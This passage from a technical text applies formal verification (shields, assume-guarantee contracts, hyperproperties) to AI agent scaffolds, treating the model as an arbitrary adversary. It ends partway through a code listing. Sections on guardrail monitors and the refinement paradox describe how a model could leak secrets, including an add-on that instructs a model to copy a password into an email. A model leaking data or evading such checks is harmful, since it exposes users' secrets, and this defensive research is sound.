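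Deciding whether an LTL formula is realizable takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a formula of length $n$, the bound grows roughly like $2^{2^n}$, which is about $10^{308}$ for $n = 10$. The usual construction turns the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that recognises the runs satisfying it, and this automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. It may also be nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to several next states. Solving the game requires a deterministic automaton, and the conversion can add a second exponential. A requirement given directly as a set of bad nodes avoids both steps and needs only the backward algorithm. A restricted form of LTL called GR(1), which is useful with fairness assumptions, also avoids the double exponential.

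### Shields

The backward algorithm finds every safe move, which gives the scaffold more than a single winning strategy. In a safety game, a scaffold that starts in its winning region can take any arrow that stays inside the region and will never lose. Any arrow that leaves the region leads to a node from which the model can force a loss. Staying inside the region is therefore the most permissive safe strategy, since it allows every move that any winning strategy would make.

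Researchers use these strategies as *shields*, which are separate components that make an agent, typically one trained by machine learning, keep to a specification. The shields that Rodríguez and colleagues study change the agent's action only when it would violate the specification. Suppose the programmer of the payment agent has not decided when to refuse a payment. The algorithm finds that refusing is always safe, and that executing is safe exactly when `spent + amount <= 100`. A shield that interferes as little as possible then executes every payment that passes this test, as the original scaffold does.

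In this example, looking one step ahead would have been enough. Now suppose the bank takes a closing fee of 5 from the same budget at the end of the run. A payment that brings spending to 98 breaks no rule, but the fee will bring it to 103. Working backwards, the algorithm first adds the closing nodes with more than 95 spent. It then adds the model nodes with more than 95 spent, because the model can answer Finish. Refusing further payments at that point does not help, because the money is already spent. The shield therefore has to refuse any payment that would take spending above 95.

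Requirements about progress usually have no most permissive strategy. If a scaffold must eventually send a report, it may wait any finite number of steps first. But a strategy that permits every finite delay also permits waiting forever, which violates the requirement.

### Hidden information

So far we have assumed that both players observe the whole state, but in practice the scaffold may not. If the bank confirms each payment one call late, the shield may be unable to determine whether a payment of 60 went through, so it can allow only what is safe in both cases. It has to treat the 60 as spent until the confirmation arrives, and will sometimes refuse a payment that would have been safe. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to delayed observations and uses shields in simulated vehicles to prevent collisions with other road users.

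The model also has limited information, because it receives only the text that the scaffold sends. Bozzelli builds this into module checking by requiring the environment to prune in the same way at any two points it cannot distinguish. This rules out some environments, so a system may satisfy more requirements.

For example, suppose a scaffold marks one of two account numbers as a trap and asks the model to name an account. The requirement is that the model could name the trap. If the model can see the mark, the requirement fails, because one possible environment always names the other account. If the mark is hidden, the model has the same options whichever account is marked. Any account it may name is the trap in one of these two cases, so the requirement holds in every environment.

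Hiding information from the model does not make a linear-time requirement, such as the budget, any easier to satisfy. An environment that prunes nothing is still allowed, and its tree contains every run, including those in which the model happens to guess a secret.

Imperfect information also makes module checking harder. For CTL and finite-state systems, the problem takes exponential time overall with either full or imperfect information. If the formula is fixed, the time is polynomial in the size of the system with full information, but Bozzelli reports that it is exponential with imperfect information.

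### Where the algorithms stop

For finite-state scaffolds, all of these problems are decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the right answer. They remain decidable for pushdown scaffolds if the environment sees everything. CTL module checking becomes undecidable if part of the stack is hidden from the environment, and Bozzelli proves that this holds even when the environment can see the stack's height. It is decidable if the whole stack is visible and only part of the control state is hidden.

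Unbounded data is sometimes manageable. Rodríguez and colleagues build on a method that, for some kinds of specification, replaces numerical conditions with true-or-false variables without changing whether the specification is realizable. In their example, the infinitely many values of $x$ fall into three cases: below 2, equal to 2 and above 2. The case above 2 can be dropped, because a value of exactly 2 leaves the system fewer ways to respond. The amounts in the payment agent similarly reduce to a few cases once the remaining budget is known.

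A scaffold that can write to an unlimited file and read back any part of it can simulate a Turing machine. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can decide for every such scaffold whether it is safe. A person can still prove one of them safe with an invariant, such as `spent <= 100`, that holds however long the agent's history grows.

### Language models in the environment's place

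This theory is decades old, but few published works apply it directly to language models. Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow proof is close to a solved safety game, but it matches the framework's steps to those of a specification and does not compute a winning region.

In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) use games for business processes in which agents, typically built on language models, make some of the decisions. Their example is a travel-expense claim that passes between a traveller, an expense handler and a manager. The process must follow its specification whatever strategies these three play. A *guardrail* for an agent is a set of permitted strategies, and the agent breaches it at the first move that no permitted strategy could have produced. This test is stricter than checking one action at a time, because a move can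 be acceptable alone and still be inconsistent with every permitted strategy.

When the specification and the agents' goals are LTL formulas, synthesising strategies again takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Once built, the monitor checks a history in time proportional to the history's length. If no strategy guarantees a goal, De Giacomo and colleagues fall back on best-effort strategies, which always exist. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in every case where it does and in at least one more. These results are theoretical, with no implementation or experiment on an actual model, and they assume that every agent sees the whole history.

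The description in *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, comes closest to module checking. Fang models the scaffold as a finite-state machine and the language model as a nondeterministic oracle inside it, and provides 23 templates for LTL requirements, including one for human approval before any high-risk tool call. The stated problem is whether *all* possible runs of the machine satisfy the requirements, which is the right question for an arbitrary model.

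Fang's experiment was narrower, checking only recordings of an agent based on GPT-4-turbo in 15 scenarios against the formulas. The best version of AgentVerify was 86.67% accurate and missed 13.33% of the violations, or two in 15. It found all six violations that human annotators had classed as catastrophic. A simpler method, which checked conditions before and after each action, was 80% accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. A version of AgentVerify that divided the agent into components and combined proofs about them was only 26.67% accurate.

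A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the stated requirement. An accuracy score cannot establish this, because even 100% would cover only the answers GPT-4-turbo gave in those runs. Soundness would require a proof that the finite-state machine includes everything the real scaffold can do, followed by a check of every path through the machine, and Fang reports neither. The machine's roughly 120 hand-designed states record the kind of operation and the tool or memory address involved, but not the arguments of a call. As described, the machine would put Pay(60) and Pay(500) in the same state, so it could not express the payment agent's budget.

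## Assume-guarantee contracts between scaffold and model

The proofs so far have let the model return any answer of the declared type. Some guarantees also require other conditions, such as the answer arriving on time, and a proof that relies on such a condition should state it. An *assume-guarantee contract* does so with a pair $(A, G)$. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) defines $A$ as what is required of a component's environment and $G$ as what the component must deliver in return.

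Treat $A$ and $G$ as sets of runs, and let $M$ contain every run that the component can produce in any environment. The component satisfies the contract if

$$M \cap A \subseteq G.$$

Two versions of the payment agent both guarantee that at most 100 leaves the account. The version with a budget check assumes only that the model's answers have the declared type. The version without the check also has to assume that the model never proposes more than the remaining budget.

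A contract $(A', G')$ *refines* $(A, G)$ if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

$$A \subseteq A' \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \cap G' \subseteq G.$$

The weaker assumption $A'$ admits every run in $A$ and more. The new guarantee must be at least as strong as the old one only on runs in $A$, because the old contract required nothing outside $A$. Any component $M$ that satisfies $(A', G')$ also satisfies $(A, G)$, since $M \cap A \subseteq M \cap A' \subseteq G'$ and $G' \cap A \subseteq G$. The checked payment agent can therefore replace the unchecked one anywhere, but not the other way round.

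*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) specifies each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions, much like the pre- and postcondition of a sequential program. Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee method (1983) covers threads that share memory. A thread's rely condition limits how other threads may change the shared variables, and its guarantee condition limits how the thread itself may change them. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives general theorems for combining such specifications in temporal logic.

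Engineers then began using contracts to design systems from separately built parts. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) gave a general mathematical model, and Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, developed a more abstract theory. In that theory, a contract consists of the environments a component must cope with and the implementations it may have. Refining a contract can add environments and remove implementations, but not the reverse.

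### When each side relies on the other

Suppose the payment agent keeps the full text of every answer in its history. The scaffold can keep the inputs it sends to the model service under the service's size limit as long as the answers are short. The service keeps its answers short as long as the inputs are under the limit. Otherwise, it returns an error message of unpredictable length. Each guarantee assumes the other, so it isn't obvious that either holds.

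If a contract is the plain implication "if $A$ holds then $G$ holds", nothing follows. Both implications are true in a run where both guarantees fail. Abadi and Lamport had used this form in their earlier *Composing Specifications*, and it has another flaw: a component may break its guarantee first, provided the environment breaks the assumption later. In their 1995 paper, Abadi and Lamport instead require the guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption. Write $A \rhd G$ for this condition:

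$$\text{for every } n:\ \text{if } A \text{ holds through step } n, \text{ then } G \text{ holds through step } n+1.$$

This costs an implementer nothing. A component could exploit the looser form only by predicting that its environment was about to misbehave.

For two *safety* properties, the circular rule is now sound:

$$\frac{G_2 \rhd G_1 \qquad\quad G_1 \rhd G_2}{G_1 \wedge G_2}$$

The proof is by induction. Before the first step, neither property has failed because nothing has happened. If both hold through step $n$, then each component's assumption has held so far, so both guarantees hold through step $n+1$. A safety property that fails must fail at some particular step, and the induction rules out every step, so neither property fails. In the example, the first overlong input could only follow an earlier overlong answer, which could only follow an even earlier overlong input.

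Abadi and Lamport's full theorem allows any number of components and an outside environment. The assumption about the environment and the components' guarantees must together imply what each component assumes. Some versions also require that no two components change their outputs in the same step, which a scaffold satisfies if it waits for each of the model's answers. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) includes time in the assumptions, which avoids circular reasoning without a fixed order of components.

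### Why the argument fails for liveness

Abadi and Lamport show the limits of the rule with two processes. One repeatedly copies `d` into `c`, the other repeatedly copies `c` into `d`, and both variables start at 0. Each process keeps its variable at 0 if the other does, and both variables do stay at 0 forever. If the guarantee is instead that its variable eventually equals 1, each process still meets it if the other does, but both variables stay at 0, so the conclusion that both guarantees hold is false.

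An agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the scaffold executes a payment once the model has confirmed it, and the model confirms a payment once it has seen the receipt. Each guarantees that it will eventually act if the other does, but neither ever acts. The induction fails because neither breaks its guarantee at any particular step. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

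A deadline changes this because it makes the requirement a safety property. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that people usually want a result within a limit such as two seconds, and that this is a safety property because a violation can be observed once the time is up. Suppose the scaffold's contract is to pay by step 10, assuming the model confirms by step 10. At step 9 the model hasn't missed its deadline, so under the "one step longer" condition the scaffold must pay by step 10 whether or not a confirmation comes. A scaffold that just waits for confirmation doesn't satisfy this contract. The circular rule is still sound, and the deadlock shows up as a failed proof about the scaffold.

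Without a deadline, the proof must handle the circular dependency some other way. Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, used induction on the number of messages for safety and arguments like those for termination for liveness. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes later rules, including one by Stark that requires non-circular dependencies and one by McMillan that handles circular ones. Abadi and Lamport advise keeping the assumption a safety property and putting any liveness assumption about the environment into the guarantee as a condition. The scaffold would then guarantee that if the model eventually confirms, the payment eventually goes out.

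### How much to assume about a model

Havoc corresponds to the contract that assumes nothing about an answer except its type, though, as before, the call must also return and change nothing else. This assumption is the weakest considered here, so a contract that uses it refines every contract with the same guarantee and a stronger assumption.

Even requiring inputs to have a certain type is an assumption, though. Abadi and Lamport write that no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment, and give the example of a circuit whose input voltage is halfway between 0 and 1. In *A Logical View of Composition* (1993), Abadi and Plotkin similarly expect a program module to behave well only when its inputs have the proper types. The payment agent avoids this problem because its parser turns any text into Pay, Finish or Other.

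The parser is a mechanism outside the model that makes an assumption about the model's output true. Such an assumption is an *enforced assumption*. Stronger assumptions can be ranked roughly as follows, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Assumption | For the payment agent | Enforced or trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Every parsed answer is Pay, Finish or Other | Enforced by the parser |
| Grammar | The text is always a well-formed Pay or Finish | Enforced by restricting the tokens the model can produce, or by rejecting other text |
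| Length | The text has at most 200 tokens | Enforced by a cut-off |
| Bounded delay | An answer arrives within 30 seconds | Enforced by a timer and a default answer |
| Fairness | If the scaffold keeps asking, the model eventually answers Pay(60) | Trusted |
| Truthful content | The amount in the answer is the amount owed | Trusted |

If the model hasn't replied when the 30-second timer expires, the scaffold records Other and continues. The time assumption therefore holds for the model and the timer together rather than for the model alone, so the proof has to include the timer. The mechanisms can also conflict. Cutting off a reply at 200 tokens may leave half a Pay command, which satisfies the length assumption but breaks the grammar.

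Fairness and truthful content are hard to enforce for different reasons. Fairness is a liveness property, so a monitor cannot report a breach at any point in a run. The scaffold could issue Pay(60) itself after enough refusals, but then the payment would no longer depend on the model.

An untrue amount, by contrast, is wrong at a definite step, but the scaffold can't recognise it without another source for the amount. If the scaffold looks the amount up in an invoice database, it relies on the database instead of the model. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) treats the model as an adversary throughout, but its goals still exclude proving that a trusted source returned true information.

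### When the assumption is false

If no run satisfies $A$, then $M \cap A$ is empty and the component satisfies $(A, G)$ for every $G$. This is *vacuity*, the contract version of `assume false`. Circular rules are especially prone to it. Abadi and Lamport sketch a simple rule for combining components and then point out that it is unsound. If every assumption and guarantee is "false", all the rule's premises hold, so one could conclude that any system satisfies "false". Their actual theorem has more complicated premises for this reason.

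A consistency check can find a contradictory assumption. For agents, I expect the more common problem to be an assumption that is consistent but untrue of the model in use, like the one the payment agent needs if it has no budget check.

Under the plain implication, an excessive request on the fifth call would void the scaffold's guarantee for the entire run, including the payment it made on the first call. Under $A \rhd G$, the "one step longer" condition means the guarantee must still hold up to and including the step at which the model breaks the assumption.

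A component might also escape its guarantee by violating its own assumption. For example, a scaffold that assumes the conversation stays below 10,000 tokens could write a very long message. Dewes and Dimitrova (2024), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, define contracts so that no output an agent chooses can violate its own assumption. The guarantees of all the other agents must together imply that assumption.

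### Contracts that hold with some probability

Some researchers would rather measure how often a model behaves than assume the worst. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a chain of three checks for agents such as care robots. A user layer compares the plan with the user's intent and with policy, an operational layer decides whether the robot may act in its present surroundings, and a functional layer controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

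$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2, \qquad \Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU},$$

where $p_{O|U}$ is the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer did, and $p_{F|OU}$ is defined similarly. With 0.99 for each layer, the lower bound is 0.97. Neither formula requires the layers to fail independently.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, the bound is wrong whenever all three layers can fail together. Suppose a shared fault makes all three fail in 1% of runs, and they never fail otherwise. The formula gives a lower bound of $0.97 + 3 \times 0.01 = 1$, but the true probability of safety is 0.99.

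The formulas' results are only as accurate as the estimates that go into them. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so standard sampling theory doesn't apply directly, and each new model requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their bounds a "certification target rather than deployable certificates".

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard constraints, which must hold at every step, from soft ones, which the agent may break if it recovers within $k$ steps. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, its chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is about 0.37. If recovery works 95% of the time, the chance that every violation over the same 100 steps is repaired is at least 0.95. This calculation assumes independent steps and compares avoiding violations with repairing them. Repair may be enough for a reply in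 the wrong tone, but it won't reverse a payment.

Bhardwaj also models an agent's drift $D$ away from its reference behaviour as

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $\alpha$ is the natural rate of drift, $\gamma$ the strength of the correction and $\sigma\,dW$ random noise. The long-run average is $\alpha/\gamma$. That follows from the equation, but nothing about a language model guarantees that its drift obeys the equation.

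For a chain of five agents, each with reliability 0.95, and four handoffs, each with reliability 0.98, Bhardwaj's product bound is about 0.71. Bhardwaj warns that such products can be too optimistic when the agents share a model, whereas Bensalem and colleagues expect correlated failures to make them too cautious. Bensalem and colleagues are right when every stage must succeed, failures are positively correlated, and the individual rates are held fixed.

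All of these probabilities depend on some distribution of inputs, and in the worst case an attacker chooses the inputs. Zheng and Yang's contracts contain no probabilities. In one of their examples, a gateway approves a payment to a merchant's alias, and a faulty adapter replaces the alias with the attacker's bank account. The adapter's signature shows only who made the change. Their contracts therefore block the payment unless there is evidence from a trusted directory that the account belongs to the alias.

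Bensalem and colleagues agree that yes-or-no certification is preferable where it is achievable, but they argue that a model's randomness makes it ill-defined for a whole system. This seems mistaken for requirements on the scaffold's actions, since a proof that covers every possible model answer already covers the random ones. Their argument is stronger for requirements that depend on the model's answers being truthful, such as "the plan matches what the user meant". Proving that the payment agent stays within its budget doesn't require a success rate, but claiming that it will probably pay the right amount does, and someone has to measure that rate again whenever the model changes.

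## Which properties survive when the model is arbitrary

A short argument about sets of runs determines which requirements hold for every model, as long as each requirement can be checked one run at a time. Secrecy can't be checked that way, and verification that uses havoc carelessly can pass a scaffold that leaks secrets.

### The run-inclusion argument

A *run* is the infinite sequence of states that an execution passes through, with the last state repeated forever if the execution stops. A *property* is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Let $\mathrm{Runs}(S,\text{havoc})$ contain every run of the scaffold $S$ when each answer is arbitrary, and let $\mathrm{Runs}(S,m)$ contain the runs that are possible with a particular model $m$. Then

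$$\mathrm{Runs}(S,m)\ \subseteq\ \mathrm{Runs}(S,\text{havoc}).$$

To prove this, follow any run of the real system step by step. The scaffold's own code does the same thing in both systems. At a model call, $m$ returns some answer of the declared type, and havoc could have returned the same one. Every step of the real run is therefore also a possible step of the havocked system. If all havocked runs have the property $P$, so do all real ones:

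$$\mathrm{Runs}(S,m)\ \subseteq\ \mathrm{Runs}(S,\text{havoc})\ \subseteq\ P.$$

The earlier refinement argument concerned the state in which a program ends, while this one covers the whole run, including runs that never end. Moon and Varshney prove their method sound in much the same way. They take any run of the real framework and use its sequence of actions to build a matching run of an abstract specification, which Dafny has already verified to be safe for every sequence of actions.

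The inclusion is also useful when a search finds no matching run. If no havocked run settles the invoice, no model can, however capable, so the fault is in the scaffold.

### Safety and liveness, exactly

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the usual formal definitions. A property $P$ is a safety property if every run $t$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states $a$ has some continuation in $P$:

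$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{safety:}\quad & t \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall u:\ t_{\le i}\,u \notin P\\
\text{liveness:}\quad & \forall a\ \exists u:\ a\,u \in P.
\end{aligned}
$$

"Defining Liveness", by Alpern and Schneider, proves that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ contain every run except those in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. Then $P$ is the intersection of $\bar P$ and $L$. $L$ is a liveness property, because otherwise some finite beginning would have all its continuations in $\bar P$ and none in $P$. Removing those continuations from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains $P$, which contradicts the definition of $\bar P$.

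The run-inclusion argument works for both safety properties, which are proved with an invariant, and liveness properties, which are proved with a variant. For example, the variant `5 - calls` proves that the agent eventually stops, whichever model it uses.

Some safety properties fail when the model is arbitrary. "The agent never stops with the invoice unpaid" is a safety property because stopping in that state is a definite and irreparable event, and a model can violate it by answering Finish on the first call. The distinction between safety and liveness determines which proof technique to use, but whether a proof exists depends on whether the scaffold can enforce the property whatever the model outputs.

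### From invariants to truthfulness

Invariants are the easiest case. For example, the payment agent's `sent` never exceeds 100. The PocketFlow proof similarly establishes that the framework reads files only inside its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stays within a step limit.

Ordering rules restrict which events may follow others. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that must not write to the network after reading a file. Similarly, the payment agent must not pay after the model has answered Finish. A ghost variable that records whether Finish has occurred turns this rule into an invariant, so the same proof technique applies. A rule that a person must approve each payment is also provable if the scaffold receives the approval directly. If the scaffold relies on the model to report the approval, a single false report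 breaks the rule.

A scaffold can enforce a resource limit, such as at most five model calls, if it does the counting itself. The limit has to apply to each run, because a limit on the average over all runs may not hold when the model is arbitrary. Suppose a system has two possible runs, which use 0 and 100 units of a resource, an average of 50. If the model always produces the second run, the average is 100.

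The module-checking example, "finishing remains possible", fails to carry over for a similar reason. It requires certain runs to exist, and replacing havoc with a real model can only remove runs.

Task completion is usually unprovable, unless the scaffold could complete the task alone or the proof adds a fairness assumption about the model.

Probabilities are undefined under havoc, which specifies the possible answers but not how likely each one is. The claim "The agent settles the invoice in 95% of runs" is therefore neither true nor false of the havocked agent. Depending on the model, the figure can be anything from 0%, for a model that always answers Finish, to 100%, for one that starts with Pay(60). Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, likewise note that requirements about the probability that a system does something need a probability measure on the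 system.

Claims that an event has probability zero survive, because an event that occurs in no havocked run has probability zero with every model. So if a particular model has a measured success rate of 95%, the budget proof also guarantees that all of those successful runs stayed within budget. Moon and Varshney leave a general theorem for combining the two kinds of guarantee to future work.

Properties about the truth or quality of a text cannot be expressed in terms of the scaffold's state, which contains amounts, counters and strings but no variable that records whether a sentence is true. Even with an exact definition of truth, a proof that the model's text is true would fail, because havoc allows every false sentence that fits the type.

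### The refinement paradox

Suppose the scaffold holds a secret bit $h$, say whether the company is about to be sold, and publishes one bit of the model's choosing:

```
havoc x
output x
```

A *possibilistic* test for secrecy checks whether the set of possible outputs depends on the secret. A program that shows the model a secret bit $h$ and outputs the model's answer passes this test when the model is arbitrary, because the answer can be 0 or 1 whatever $h$ is. But the model may always answer with $h$. The program is then equivalent to `output h`, which fails the test and reveals the secret completely, since it can output only 0 when $h$ is 0 and only 1 when $h$ is 1.

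The run-inclusion argument has not failed. With each run written as a pair of secret and output, the leaking program's runs are a subset of the original's:

$$\{(0,0),(1,1)\}\ \subseteq\ \{(0,0),(0,1),(1,0),(1,1)\}.$$

Neither remaining run is wrong in itself. Output 0 was harmless in the original program because it could also occur when the secret was 1, but the model removed the run in which that happened.

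This is the *refinement paradox*, which Jacob described in 1988 and McLean took up in the 1990s. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* illustrates it with a visible variable `v` and a hidden variable `h` of the same type. The statement "choose `v` from the type" reveals nothing about `h`, but ordinary refinement allows a programmer to replace it with `v := h`. Similarly, an agent's scaffold could send its secrets to the model, publish whatever the model returns, and still pass a possibilistic test under havoc.

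Clarkson and Schneider worked out which requirements are immune. They define a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of runs, that is, as the set of systems that a policy permits. Secrecy is a hyperproperty because it concerns how runs relate to each other, and as Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, puts it in general terms, requirements about information flow cannot be judged from individual executions. A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is *subset-closed* if

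$$T \in \mathbf{H}\ \text{ and }\ T' \subseteq T \quad\Rightarrow\quad T' \in \mathbf{H}.$$

Ordinary refinement preserves exactly these hyperproperties. Every requirement on single runs gives a subset-closed one, since removing runs cannot introduce a bad run.

Some forms of secrecy are subset-closed too. *Observational determinism* requires that any two runs that look alike to an outsider at the start continue to look alike. A violation is a pair of runs, and removing runs cannot create a new pair. *Generalized noninterference* requires that for any two runs there be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, so the requirement fails if that third run is removed. Lamport and Schneider express this distinction with quantifiers. A requirement that only quantifies over all runs survives refinement, whereas one that also requires some run to exist may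 not.

A proof that the havocked scaffold is observationally deterministic would therefore carry over to every model, but hardly any useful scaffold has this property. If the scaffold publishes anything the model writes, the public outputs of two havocked runs can differ because the model gave different answers, even if the model never saw the secret.

Morgan changes the definition of refinement instead. For each hidden variable, his semantics keeps a "shadow", the set of values the variable could still have given everything an observer has seen. A refinement may enlarge the shadow but not shrink it. The statement `v := h` shrinks the shadow to a single value, so it no longer refines the free choice of `v`. Programmers can follow this rule by not writing `v := h`, but nobody can make a language model follow it, and saying that a particular model does is a claim about that model's behaviour.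 The problem disappears if the scaffold keeps `h` out of the model's input, because an answer then cannot depend on `h` through that input.

### Choosing a strategy instead of a value

A better definition of secrecy uses the model's strategies. Fix one strategy $\sigma$. Run the scaffold twice with this strategy, with the secret $h$ in one run and $h'$ in the other and everything else the same, and compare what an outsider sees. The requirement is

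$$\text{for all } \sigma, h, h':\quad \mathrm{out}(S,\sigma,h) = \mathrm{out}(S,\sigma,h').$$

Three small scaffolds show how it works:

- The model reads $h$, and the scaffold publishes the answer. This fails, because one strategy is to copy $h$.
- The model does not read $h$, and the scaffold publishes the answer. This passes. The strategy receives the same input in both runs, so it gives the same answer.
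- The model does not read $h$, and the scaffold uses the answer as an encryption key, publishing $h \oplus x$ (which is $h$ if $x$ is 0 and the opposite bit if $x$ is 1). This fails, because a model that always answers 0 leaves the secret unencrypted.

Only the comparison under a common strategy separates the safe scaffold from the other two. The possibilistic test accepts all three scaffolds, and observational determinism rejects all three. In the encryption example, poorly chosen keys from the model are enough to leak the secret, even if the model doesn't have the secret and isn't trying to reveal it.

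The idea predates language models. *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* (O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, 2006) represents the behaviour of a program's users as strategies, to rule out attacks that exploit refinement while still allowing outsiders to see some nondeterminism. Clark and Hunt, in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, trace strategies back to Wittbold and Johnson (1990) and show that fixed streams of inputs are enough for deterministic programs. Using fixed streams for a language model's answers needs care, because if both runs use the same stream, the answers cannot depend on the secret, and the test misses a model that copies the secret.

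For properties of single runs, choosing a value at each call and choosing a strategy at the outset give the same verdict. Every strategy produces a run that havoc allows. Conversely, take any havocked run. The sequence of inputs that the model has seen grows with every call, so no two calls in the run have the same history, and some strategy gives exactly these answers to these histories. Therefore

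$$\mathrm{Runs}(S,\text{havoc}) = \bigcup_{\sigma} \mathrm{Runs}(S,\sigma).$$

Checking every run in the union is the same as checking every run of every strategy. But secrecy compares runs, and the union mixes runs from different strategies. The possibilistic test can therefore go wrong by accepting a covering run that belongs to a different strategy. Checking observational determinism on the union can also give the wrong result, because two runs from different strategies may differ in a way that no single model would show.

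A verifier need not enumerate strategies. Clarkson and Schneider show that if a violation never involves more than $k$ runs, one can check $k$ copies of the system side by side for an ordinary safety property. For two copies of a scaffold, the model call becomes:

```
if seen1 == seen2:
    havoc a
    answer1, answer2 := a, a
else:
    havoc answer1
    havoc answer2
```

`seen1` and `seen2` are the complete sequences of inputs that the model has received in each copy. A single strategy must give both copies the same answer while these sequences are equal, but it may give any two answers once they differ. An invariant can then show that the public outputs match. If the secret never reaches the model's input, the sequences stay equal throughout. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) and the PerMIT project address machine-checked information-flow proofs for agents.

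This scheme also covers random models, because each random draw fixes a strategy. If the draw does not depend on the secret, and each strategy produces the same output whichever secret the scaffold holds, then the probability of each output is also the same for every secret. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines *probabilistic noninterference* for agents, which allows the output distributions to differ by at most some $\delta$. The result above is the strictest case, $\delta = 0$. The paper uses the definition as a yardstick and does not claim that its own defence satisfies it.

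### What a failed proof means

When a proof fails, a verifier often returns a counterexample, a run that violates the requirement. For the payment agent without a budget check, this might be a run in which the model outputs Pay(500). The model in use may never produce that output, in which case the counterexample is *spurious*, meaning that the run is possible in the havocked system but not in the real one.

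Some spurious counterexamples come from a weak invariant and are easy to remove. If the invariant is only `sent <= 100`, the verifier can start from a state where `spent` is lower than `sent`, which no run reaches. Adding `sent = spent` to the invariant, as in the earlier budget proof, excludes that state, and the verifier can confirm from the scaffold's code that the equality always holds.

There is no code to consult for Pay(500). Excluding it soundly requires a specification of the model that rules it out and a reason to believe the model meets that specification. With the model's randomness switched off, a tester can feed it the exact history in the counterexample and see whether it answers Pay(500). If it doesn't, that run is ruled out, but other histories could still lead to the same answer, and an attacker who controls the invoice text can choose among them.

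Li and colleagues give an example in which the uncertainty is unavoidable. An add-on for an agent contains code that sends an email, along with English instructions that tell the model what to write. Two versions of the add-on have identical code, but one instructs the model to use a fixed template and the other instructs it to copy a password into the message. If the password is in the model's input, a secrecy proof over all of the model's possible strategies fails for both versions, although a model that follows its instructions leaks the password only in the second. They prove that a reviewer whose evidence leads to the same verdict on both versions cannot soundly exempt either one from checks when the email is sent.

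Even a spurious counterexample shows that the scaffold would not stop the failure if the model gave those answers. The designer can add a check, keep secrets away from the model, or write down the missing condition as an assumption about the model. A designer who dismisses the counterexample as unrealistic is making the same assumption without writing it down.

| Requirement | Example | With an arbitrary model |
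|---|---|---|
| Invariant | `sent` never exceeds 100 | Provable, and then true for every model |
| Ordering rule | No payment follows Finish | Provable, and then true for every model |
| Resource limit | At most 5 model calls per run | Provable, and then true for every model |
| Continued possibility | With no call limit, the agent can still finish | True under havoc, possibly false for a given model |
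| Task completion | The agent pays the invoice | Unprovable unless the scaffold could do it alone |
| Probability | The agent pays in 95% of runs | Undefined without a distribution |
| Truth or quality | The agent's explanation of a payment is true | Not expressible |
| Secrecy, by possible outputs | The same payments are possible whatever the secret | True under havoc, possibly false for a given model |
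| Secrecy, by common strategy | Each strategy leads to the same payments whatever the secret | Provable, and then true for every model |

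## When replacing a model call by an arbitrary value is sound

The proofs so far replace each model call with `havoc answer`. This is sound if the call only returns an answer of the declared type. A call to a real model service can do more than that, and a verifier can't detect it because the service's code isn't part of the program it checks.

Suppose the scaffold makes a model call in state $s$, where $s$ contains every value that its later steps can read. Let $e$ be the effects on the outside world while the call lasts, $o$ the outcome (an answer, an error, or no return at all) and $s'$ the state afterwards, leaving aside the answer itself. $\mathrm{Real}(s)$ is the set of triples $(e,o,s')$ that the real call can produce, and $\mathrm{Abs}(s)$ is the set that the verifier considers. The replacement is sound if

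$$\mathrm{Real}(s) \subseteq \mathrm{Abs}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ in which the scaffold can make the call.}$$

Every real run is then also a run of the abstract program, so any requirement on single runs carries over. For a plain havoc,

$$\mathrm{Abs}(s) = \{(\text{no effects},\ a,\ s) : a \in \mathrm{Answer}\}.$$

The real call must therefore return a value of the declared type, leave $s$ unchanged, and have no effect on the outside world. The abstract call must be able to return a different value each time, nothing else may change while the scaffold waits, and no later assumption may rule out values that the model can return. Each program below except the last passes verification and then fails because one of these conditions does not hold.

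### Every outcome needs a place in the type

This version of the payment agent catches errors from the model service and tries again:

```
while calls < 5:
    try:
        text  = call_model(build_input(history))
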